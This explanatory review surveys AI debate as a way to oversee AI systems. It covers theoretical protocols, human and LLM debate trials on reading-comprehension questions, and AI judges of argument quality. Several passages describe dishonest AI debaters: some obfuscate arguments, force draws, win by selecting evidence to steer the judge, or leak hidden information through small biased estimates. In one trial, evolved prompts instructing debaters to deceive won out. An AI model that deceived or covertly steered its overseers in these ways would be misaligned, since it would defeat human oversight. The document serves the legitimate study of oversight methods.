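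A losing debater can also benefit from leaving the debate undecided. In Bowman's scheme the reward depends on the judge's confidence, so a dishonest debater who expects the judge to be 90% sure of the truth does better by confusing her until she returns to 50%. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about their winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is unusable. The honest debater's job also becomes harder, because it has to prove its own case in full as well as refute its opponent's.

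Anthropic's 2023 experiments did not test any of this, because the judge had to pick an answer every time. Michael and colleagues let judges stay undecided in their debates between people, but according to Bowman, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

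## Debate rules with mathematical guarantees

Theorists at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities have tried to write rules of debate under which an obfuscated argument cannot win, and to prove that they work. Such a proof must show completeness, meaning that Alice can win whatever Bob does if her answer is right, and soundness, meaning that Bob can stop her if it is wrong. It must also limit the work that the honest debater and the judge must do, since the 2018 result already covers debaters with unlimited computing power.

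Most of these proofs treat human judgement as a black box. A debater or judge can ask a person a question but can't inspect how the person reached the answer. Without this restriction there would be less need for an opponent. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how a single untrusted adviser can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the method requires an exact description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid this requirement by making two advisers compete.

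### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate limits the work of the honest debaters as well as the judge. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If it follows from the steps it relies on, Alice wins. A person judging a debate about a long contract would read only a few sentences, and the same number if the contract were ten times as long. An honest debater needs little more computing than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

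People disagree, so a second version of the rules has Alice state the probability that a person would agree with each step. Suppose a researcher asks her to combine the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure.

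The number of raters depends on how far small differences in judgement can add up. Suppose that changing the probability of every human answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$. The number of answers the judge needs then grows with $K^2$, however long the argument is. With $K=1$, the published protocol still needs about 20 million answers for one disputed step. Proofs often use far larger constants than practice would need, so this figure gives little idea of how many answers a real debate would take.

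The rules defeat obfuscated arguments because Bob can go through the steps about as fast as Alice can write them. In the example with the large number, Alice would have to write out the divisions that rule out a factor in each of the 1,024 ranges. Neither debater has time to do them, so she can't make the argument. But she also can't defend a true answer if the complete argument for it is too long to write out.

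Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict very accurately how a person would answer any question. They leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some of the questions.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let the debaters divide up a question as they go, as in 2018, but change who has to find the mistake. (Three of them first published the protocol in 2025.) Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person judges the last subclaim.

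Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, depending on whether she has its direction right. In every round except the last, the rules compare Bob's earlier probability for a claim with what his new probabilities for its subclaims imply, so he can't call a claim improbable and then accept everything that supports it.

In the example with the large number, Bob can resist the argument without knowing where the mistake is. He says that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the 1,024 ranges contains a factor, and that each range has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being that one. Alice can't expect to gain by betting at these odds. If she picks a range and bets that it contains no factor, she gains 1/1,024 of a point almost every time but loses 1,023/1,024 of a point once in 1,024 times, so her average gain is exactly zero.

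The general proof shows that some version of Bob can always give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computing than she does. Bob's extra computing stays small only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts, because the limit on his work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. A real debate about the large number would therefore have to divide the ranges in stages.

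The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose she gives a sound argument with 1,024 necessary steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He has rejected a true conclusion outright, but his probability for each step is off by less than 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting him.

Completeness therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The argument with 1,024 necessary steps has a $\rho$ of 1,024. For the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, $\rho$ is 4 if two thirds of them do.

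Soundness doesn't require stability, so when an argument isn't stable enough, the protocol rejects a true answer instead of accepting a false one. This is the safer error, but the stability requirement rules out many arguments, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A program might qualify if so many overlapping tests support it that no single test is decisive.

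The main theorem in the earlier version was wrong because it defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and used each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected theorem is sound as far as anyone knows, but overseers who rely on a proof also depend on people having checked it.

### Ninety-nine papers

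The three newcomers then wrote a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Its example is an AI system that has written a social science paper and must defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 qualify.

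If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice has misdescribed at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to have read any of the 66 papers. He picks one at random, and his chance of picking a misdescribed paper is at least 17 in 66, or about a quarter.

Now suppose she claims only 50 of the 99 papers. A single misdescribed paper would overturn her conclusion, and a random check would find it only one time in 50. Under the new rules, Bob may object that the claim is too sensitive to error. If its sensitivity exceeds a limit that everyone accepted in advance, Alice loses at once.

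Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which is the same $\rho$ as in the stability condition. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. Every set $S$ of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob makes the overall total as small as he can:

$$\rho=\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in S} t_i\ge 1 \text{ for every such } S.$$

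He then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, which gives him at least a 1 in $\rho$ chance of hitting an error. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1 and $\rho$ is 50.

A person may not be able to judge whether a paper is correct, so the debaters treat the chosen paper as a new claim and split it again. After $d$ rounds of splitting, a person judges one small claim. The chance of catching a false answer is then at least $1/\rho^d$, so Bob needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to catch it. Searching the whole tree would mean checking $q^d$ final claims, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. With three rounds and 99 subclaims per split, that is 970,299 claims.

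| Papers Alice claims, of 99 | Errors needed to overturn her | $\rho$ | One check succeeds | $\rho^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |

The savings are large when a claim has a comfortable majority and the claims at every level have a similar margin. Bob needs about 174 debates to be 95% sure of catching a false claim in the second row.

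If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice wins all of those debates, so a single loss proves that she lied. The theorem defines the human judge's answer to each final claim as correct. If the judge were wrong about 1% of these claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 174 debates about 83% of the time. The overseer would then have to run more debates and compare how often Alice loses with how often the judge errs.

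The result also depends on the rule everyone accepted at the start. In the sample Lazic and his co-authors examined, more papers counted littermates wrongly than correctly. If the official in the rat study agreed to accept any assumption that most informative papers share, Alice could win honestly even though the analysis was wrong. Li and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a paper be correct as well as supportive. Somebody must then decide whether each paper is correct, which the official couldn't do for the report on her desk.

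Bob argues very little in this protocol. He solves an optimisation problem and draws a subclaim at random, which an ordinary program could do. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. In one of their methods, a single adviser does the work and the judge spot-checks the human answers it relied on. This works if the result would still hold if a small fraction of those answers were wrong, and the number of checks is roughly one divided by that fraction. But the whole procedure must be fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice decide how to split each claim as the debate proceeds.

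### How strong the guarantees are

A dominant strategy is one that a player can't improve on, whatever the opponent does. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is dominant for both debaters, Alice and Bob. Bob can follow the same instructions whatever strategy Alice uses, and they specify exactly what he has to compute.

Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. For every dishonest Alice, some Bob can limit her gains, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure cannot be run, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a usable way to find him. For training, they recommend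 updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he keeps up with her current strategy.

The two protocols' guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee. If training reaches the equilibrium and the conditions hold, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but that fraction could include the few questions on which an error would be dangerous. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a worst-case guarantee. If Alice answers any question wrongly, enough debates about that question will almost certainly expose her.

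Both guarantees still require a capable Alice. To win honestly, she must split the question in a stable enough way and know the answers to the subclaims. She loses if she can see that an answer is right but can't break it into parts that she can also answer.

Li and colleagues also prove that better rules of this kind would hardly help. Suppose the best available way of splitting a question has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels. To reach the right verdict 90% of the time, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement at least $0.8\rho^d$ times, or 47 times for the second row of the table. This count includes both the answers Bob predicts and those the judge collects from people. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree of claims. If he and the judge ask too few questions, then however they choose them, there is a set of errors that would overturn the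 conclusion and that they will probably miss.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box and assumes that all the final claims are different. With real people, knowing the answer to one claim often helps to predict the answers to others, and a protocol that used this might do better. Li and colleagues regard dropping the black-box assumption as one of the few ways forward, but they don't yet know what should replace it.

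### How much the judge has to read

A judge's time usually costs more than a computer's. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

The calculation behind an answer can be represented as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits if there are $s$ gates, and three more bits: Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. For about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more.

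For any question of length $n$ that debate can settle, this method provably lets the judge reach the answer by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. No method can use fewer than $\log_2 n$ bits if the answer depends on every bit of the question, and letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits takes only around 20 readings, however complex the problem. This is slightly too generous, because the number does depend on complexity. Twenty is the minimum for an answer that depends on all million bits, and for a calculation with a million million gates their method would take about 43, which is still tiny.

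The theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments. The small number of readings also depends on Bob examining everything Alice wrote. People also don't read arguments one bit at a time. To check one step in the 200-page rat study, the official might need a definition from page 12 and some idea of what a litter average is. Nobody has yet measured whether debates between real language models need as little reading as those in the theorem.

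### Learning to debate

The guarantees mostly concern debaters who already know how to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that debate is a training method, and that a model won't necessarily find a winning strategy just because one exists. They also think AI systems are more likely to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned than by solving harder computational problems, and they want theory to start from learning.

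In one model, Alice and Bob face a series of questions before a judge whose standards they don't know. For each question, Alice proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells them the true answer. The theory concerns how many wrong answers Alice proposes over the series.

In one example, Alice and Bob repeatedly debate the same yes-or-no question, and Alice can use either of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says, while the weak one lets Bob determine the verdict. If Bob tries to minimise his worst-case losses, he has no reason to prefer one reply to another, because in the worst case Alice always uses the strong argument and he loses every time. He may as well agree with her. One time in four, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, Bob agrees, and she keeps winning with that answer forever.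 If the training penalises Bob only for losses he could have avoided, he always disagrees, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

This correction isn't always enough. In another example, opposed debaters can meet the corrected standard and still get half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training models to cooperate deserves more attention.

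Their cooperating debaters want to find the truth, but the case for debate starts from the worry that AI systems may not want to. Since nobody in the model sees the true answers, a developer couldn't reward the debaters directly for making fewer mistakes. The examples are artificial and show what can happen under these assumptions, not what usually happens. They do establish that opposition can reduce how much is learned, which the earlier theorems ignored.

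The results on judges' errors are more troubling for training with debate. In ordinary learning from examples, where the learner sees the right answers, $k$ false labels cause roughly $k$ extra mistakes. In this model of debate, if a cooperating pair would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes to something proportional to $kd$ for some types of judge. The debaters can't recognise a wrong verdict, so each wrong verdict may mislead them about many later questions. The best method that Lechner and colleagues found makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average.

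### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the debaters learn to play honestly and the judge reaches the right verdict, the rules leave debaters free to choose which true things the judge hears. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by three researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examines this freedom. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove that it is with many pieces of evidence. If the debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, it can choose the evidence that points that way. It still wins honestly, but the judge also forms an opinion about the cause of the damage, which nobody debated.

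Researchers have studied mathematically how a debater in doubly-efficient debate can pass the judge information unrelated to the question. The judge has to tolerate small errors in a debater's stated probabilities, because even honest estimates vary. A debater can use that tolerance to lean slightly but consistently in one direction. If the lean is small enough, it hardly affects who wins, but the information it conveys adds up from round to round. Over a long debate, the judge can therefore receive a good deal of this information, even though no single statement is inaccurate enough to challenge.

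They propose letting Bob object to a persistent bias over a run of recent rounds, as well as to a single estimate. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many rounds and a steady bias doesn't, so a check over 100 rounds can detect a bias about a tenth as large as a check on one round can. In their analysis, an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins at most once in 150 debates.

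This makes more work for the judge, since checking a run of rounds requires collecting human answers for all of them. The check also compares what Alice reports with what people would say. It would probably show no gap for a debater who describes cracks in the bridge accurately but mentions only those that better maintenance would have prevented.

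## Debates in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran the first larger trials of debate in ordinary English, with people and language models as debaters. The main ones used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Someone who has read the whole story can usually find the answer, but general knowledge hardly helps. The judge had only two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

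One question asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story has no bounty hunters, but the ship does tell its passengers that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. The writers assigned to argue for the two answers both quoted this line, and the one with the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters would want their captives in good condition.

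### Two null results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 experienced writers argue for assigned answers to questions about stories. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the question, they had the story alone, the story and both sides' excerpts, or the story, excerpts and arguments. The excerpts made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help, and they did best with the excerpts alone.

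Neither writer had responded to the other, so the judges may have needed to see rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired new writers to rebut the arguments, selected the 16 best judges from a trial group of 32, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain, and the scoring at first rewarded abstaining when they were less than 60% sure. With the story and excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. After the researchers raised the threshold to 75%, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with the arguments (13.3%) as without them (13.7%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

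### Hiding the story

In both earlier experiments, judges could skim the story. Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to it beyond what the debaters chose to show them. The study used questions that all readers with unlimited time had answered correctly but most readers with only 45 seconds had got wrong. Of the 19 people who served as debaters and judges, 12 were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

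Each debater could write 750 characters per round, of which 250 could be certified quotations. The software highlighted these in yellow, so the judge knew that they came word for word from the story. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's and then took turns. After each round, the judge could ask questions and had to say how probable she thought each answer was. She also decided when to stop. A consultant had the space of two debaters. (Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time may make consultancy too easy to beat.)

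The scoring rule was logarithmic and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round, so the judge had to decide whether another round would raise her expected score by more than that. Suppose she is 80% sure of one answer. If she stops, she scores −0.32 if she is right and −2.32 if she is wrong, which averages −0.72 if her confidence is justified. Now suppose she expects another round to leave her either 90% sure (two chances in three) or 60% sure (one chance in three). Her average score would rise to −0.64, or −0.69 after the penalty, so she should continue. If she expects the round to move her only to 85% or 75%, her average score would rise by about 0.01, which is less than the penalty, so she should stop.

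Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Even experts who knew the story would probably have agreed with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous and some answers in the key were wrong.

The debates also had fewer rounds than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 against 4.0. But the debaters together wrote more per round than a consultant did. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round suggests that judges had only about 11% less expert text to read in the debates.

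The judges' average scores are less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who immediately declared 50% and stopped would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancy judges would have scored better on average by declaring 50% immediately. They were right three times out of four, but they lost points for long conversations and were often confident when they were wrong.

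The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The researchers began the debates in February 2023 and added consultancies only in June, by which time the group of participants had changed. After they adjusted for differences between judges, the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

The same study also tested GPT-4 as the expert, again with human judges. Accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it defended one as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. It also repeated itself as a debater. Of the text it quoted, 35% had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

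### Two predictions from the mistakes

In the sessions between people, the most common mistakes were that the honest debater neglected important evidence (46% of failed debates) and that the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant (52% of failed consultancies). Only about two dozen sessions of each kind failed, so these percentages represent roughly 11 debates and 13 consultancies.

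Greater skill may have opposite effects in debate and consultancy. In debate, judges would be right more often because a better honest debater would find the passage that a weaker one overlooks. A dishonest consultant with more skill would hide that passage more reliably, since nobody else in a consultancy has read the story. The prediction about debate is less certain because the dishonest debater would improve too, so it holds only if skill helps the honest side more.

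The comparison between GPT-4 and people fits both predictions. When the experts were people, who argued more skillfully than GPT-4, judges were more accurate in debates (84% against 78%) and less accurate in consultancies (74% against 80%). But neither difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill at arguing.

In a third of the failed debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer her final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round in these cases.

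### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the predictions by making AI debaters more persuasive without training them. In their main method, best-of-N sampling, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, then read each version alongside a stock reply in which the opponent insisted on being right. The debater used the version that made GPT-4-Turbo most confident in the debater's side. This selection ignored which answer was correct, so it rewarded only persuasion.

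The researchers entered 20 debaters in a tournament and rated each on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo with a choice of 16 arguments rated 141 points higher than Claude 2.1 with no choice, which corresponds to winning 69% of debates between them. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions to see whether more persuasive pairs led judges to the truth more often.

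Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. Each debater had 150 words per argument, and a consultant had 300. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story's text apart from capitalization and punctuation. The table gives results for the 16-version method. The AI judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story.

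| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

GPT-4-Turbo did no better than chance when given only the question, so it was probably not remembering the stories from its training data. Human judges working from debates were almost as accurate as people who can read the story. When they couldn't question the debaters, the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time, and these made up 65% of all verdicts. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

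This reversed the disappointing result with GPT-4 from the year before. The new debaters had more careful prompts and chose their best arguments, though the judges and questions also differed.

Both predictions held for AI judges. In debates, accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings for each of three judge models. Debaters arguing for the right answer had an advantage, which grew with skill. In consultancies, choosing among more arguments helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so they had more room to improve at lying.

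Human judges reached less accurate verdicts with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4 models in any earlier round of testing. The human judges' 161 mistakes also followed the earlier pattern. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the failed debates, and the judge had been unable to extract key evidence in 74% of the failed consultancies.

The fall in accuracy under consultancy is probably due more to the AI judge than to consultancy itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At that rate, its accuracy could not exceed 60%, because even if it believed every honest consultant, it would also have to believe at least 80% of the dishonest ones. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress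 on Debate*, Julian Michael also described the judge as far too easy for a consultant to exploit. Arnesen, Rein and Michael repeated the comparison with a judge they had trained not to favour consultants. Accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill, by 4 percentage points over training, but did not change with the consultants' skill.

The finding that stronger debaters make judges more accurate has replicated better, although the effect may be smaller in other experiments. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found the effect on several tasks where judges could not see the article, but it was weaker than in Khan's experiment. They also saw no clear increase in the advantage of arguing for the truth as debaters got stronger.

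Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, also used QuALITY but improved the debaters in a different way. They kept the debating instructions that won most often and had a model write new variations, for 20 generations. In one test with ten questions, the instructions' Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with judge accuracy. But the researchers had deliberately kept some of the instructions bad for comparison, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. In a larger run, instructions to argue rationally led for most generations, but instructions to deceive overtook them in the last two.

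### Arguments or quotations?

A judge who can't see the story needs facts from it, and a debate supplies them. The debaters might therefore help mostly by retrieving relevant sentences, and only a little by arguing about them. Elasky and colleagues think this probably explains some of the gains, because debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text.

Khan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by removing either the quotations or the arguments. With arguments alone, the AI judge was less accurate than with both. With quotations alone, it was much more accurate than with both. The debaters' own words therefore helped the dishonest side on balance. Khan and colleagues kept them in the main experiment because people find a bare list of quotations unnatural to read. (In a survey during the trials, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.)

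Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects of hearing both sides and hearing them answer each other. They compared four arrangements, with small AI models as the experts:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

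Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides, before any rebuttal. The other two may not be due to rebuttals either, because the debaters and consultants had received different training. Single-round debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Extra rounds also didn't make the AI judges more accurate in Khan's experiment or Kenton's.

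Retrieval also helps to explain why the 2022 experiments found no benefit from the arguments. Michael and colleagues had attributed their better result to longer debates, questions from the judge and the hidden story. But Khan's human judges did equally well when they couldn't ask questions, and the AI judges didn't need more rounds, so the hidden story is the most likely of the three reasons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw the arguments with judges who saw only excerpts chosen by both sides. If most of the benefit of debate comes from those excerpts, the second group already had it, and the arguments would probably add little.

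The number of quotations can't be the whole explanation. In Michael's experiment, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still avoid the sentence that matters, while an opposing debater has a strong reason to quote it. Competition may therefore improve the choice of evidence even if the judge ignores everything else the debaters write. Rebuttals may also have mattered more in the debates between people. The judges rated human debaters well above GPT-4 for engaging with their opponents' arguments, but nobody tested the human debates with the rebuttals removed.

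Finding the right sentence in a long document is useful, but helping someone judge reasoning beyond her ability is a greater achievement. Kenton and colleagues found that every AI judge, including those weaker than the debaters, did best when it read the article itself, so debate in these experiments was a substitute for reading. The official with the 200-page rat study can read all of it, but she doesn't know what follows from it. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should also give debaters an advantage in reasoning, creativity and general knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accepted this criticism and used hidden information as only one of several ways to put the judge at a disadvantage.

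### What a quotation can prove

The judge could rely on verified quotations even when she trusted neither debater. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with this kind of evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story that supported the wrong answer, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not tell which to believe.

The software checks only that the quoted words appear in the text. That is nearly enough for fiction, because what the narrator reports about the ship is normally true. But a report on an experiment can contain mistakes, such as the imagined copying error on page 43 of the rat study, and the software would verify a quotation that contained one. To correct the mistake, the honest debater would need other evidence that the official could trust, such as the laboratory's dosing records.

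Quotations are also poor evidence that something is missing. The honest side in the dispute about the alien ship can only assert that the story never mentions bounty hunters and hope the judge notices when its opponent fails to quote a line that does. The honest players in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had the same difficulty, because they couldn't show a gap. Khan and colleagues thought that in 26% of the failed debates with human judges, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

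For other subjects, Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could run a disputed program in front of the judge or propose an experiment on an unsettled scientific question. They are less sure what to do about knowledge that comes from long experience or thousands of examples, which an expert may be unable to reduce to a few checkable facts. For example, a statistician knows from experience that pups from the same litter tend to have similar weights. The verdict on the rat study depends on this fact, which may not appear anywhere in the report.

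## AI judges that grade the quality of arguments

A judge who can't check a conclusion can still grade the argument for it. Teachers grade essays this way when the question has no agreed answer. Developers now use AI models to grade arguments similarly, to test other models and to supply rewards in training.

Grading needs a standard. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined older theories of good argument into a scheme that *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes as the most commonly adopted. It has three main dimensions:

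- Logical quality, or cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it.
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience. Graders consider the author's credibility, the emotional appeal, and the clarity, tone and order of the text.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: the argument helps people to resolve a disagreement. It should be a fair thing to raise, move the discussion forward and deal with the main objections.

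There are 15 grades, including those for the subdimensions and one for overall quality. The conditions for cogency come from the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. Because it is often unclear whether a premise is true, they require premises to be acceptable, meaning the audience has good reason to believe them.

One argument in the collection that Wachsmuth and colleagues graded favours working for the common good. Its author writes that people who do so can change the world forever, and gives the founding fathers, Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King as examples. On the scale that the graders used, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), one might grade it like this:

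- Cogency: 2. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) call the premises largely acceptable and relevant, but leave open whether they suffice. They probably don't, because a few famous successes can't show how often such efforts succeed. Edison also made a good deal of money from his inventions, so he could serve as an example for the other side.
- Effectiveness: 2. The names are admired and the order is simple, but the author misspells "a lot" and trails off with "many more".
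- Reasonableness: 1. The author ignores the obvious objection that people who pursue their own interests often benefit others too.

Another grader could reasonably give a 3 for effectiveness or a 1 for cogency.

### How far graders agree

The three experts who graded the collection were co-authors of the 2017 study, so they presumably knew the definitions well. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Wachsmuth and Werner later wrote a simple program that graded arguments from text features such as pronouns, spelling mistakes and length. On five of the 15 dimensions, it came closer to the experts' majority grade than one of the experts did.

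An AI judge can disagree with a person about as often as another person would. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debatable Intelligence* with 631 debate speeches, each scored from 1 to 5 by 15 experienced raters. They replaced one rater at a time with an AI model and measured whether agreement fell. For some of the 23 models, agreement didn't fall, and for Qwen-72B it rose slightly. The stronger models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B and the raters both gave speeches by human experts about 4, but Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the raters' average.

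Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested the three dimensions separately. They had 12 open-weight models, all well behind today's best, compare pairs of arguments and answer "A", "B" or "tie". The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the human rater 53% of the time on each dimension, while always answering "A" would have agreed 46–48% of the time. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for the model, but they give always answering "A" a kappa of 0.41–0.44, which would be zero under the usual formula, so the percentages are a safer guide. The model did better when the researchers combined its comparisons into rankings, which had a correlation of 0.48 with the human rankings, against 0.12 for always answering "A". Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

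In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 AI models mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. All 29 graders received the official marking rules and a model answer. In the 10 cases where the rules fully determined the mark, all the graders gave similar marks. In the other five, the examiners split two to one, and 22 of the 26 models agreed or nearly agreed with the majority. A developer who chooses the AI judge that agrees best with a panel of experts will therefore tend to get one that does not reflect the minority's reading of the law.

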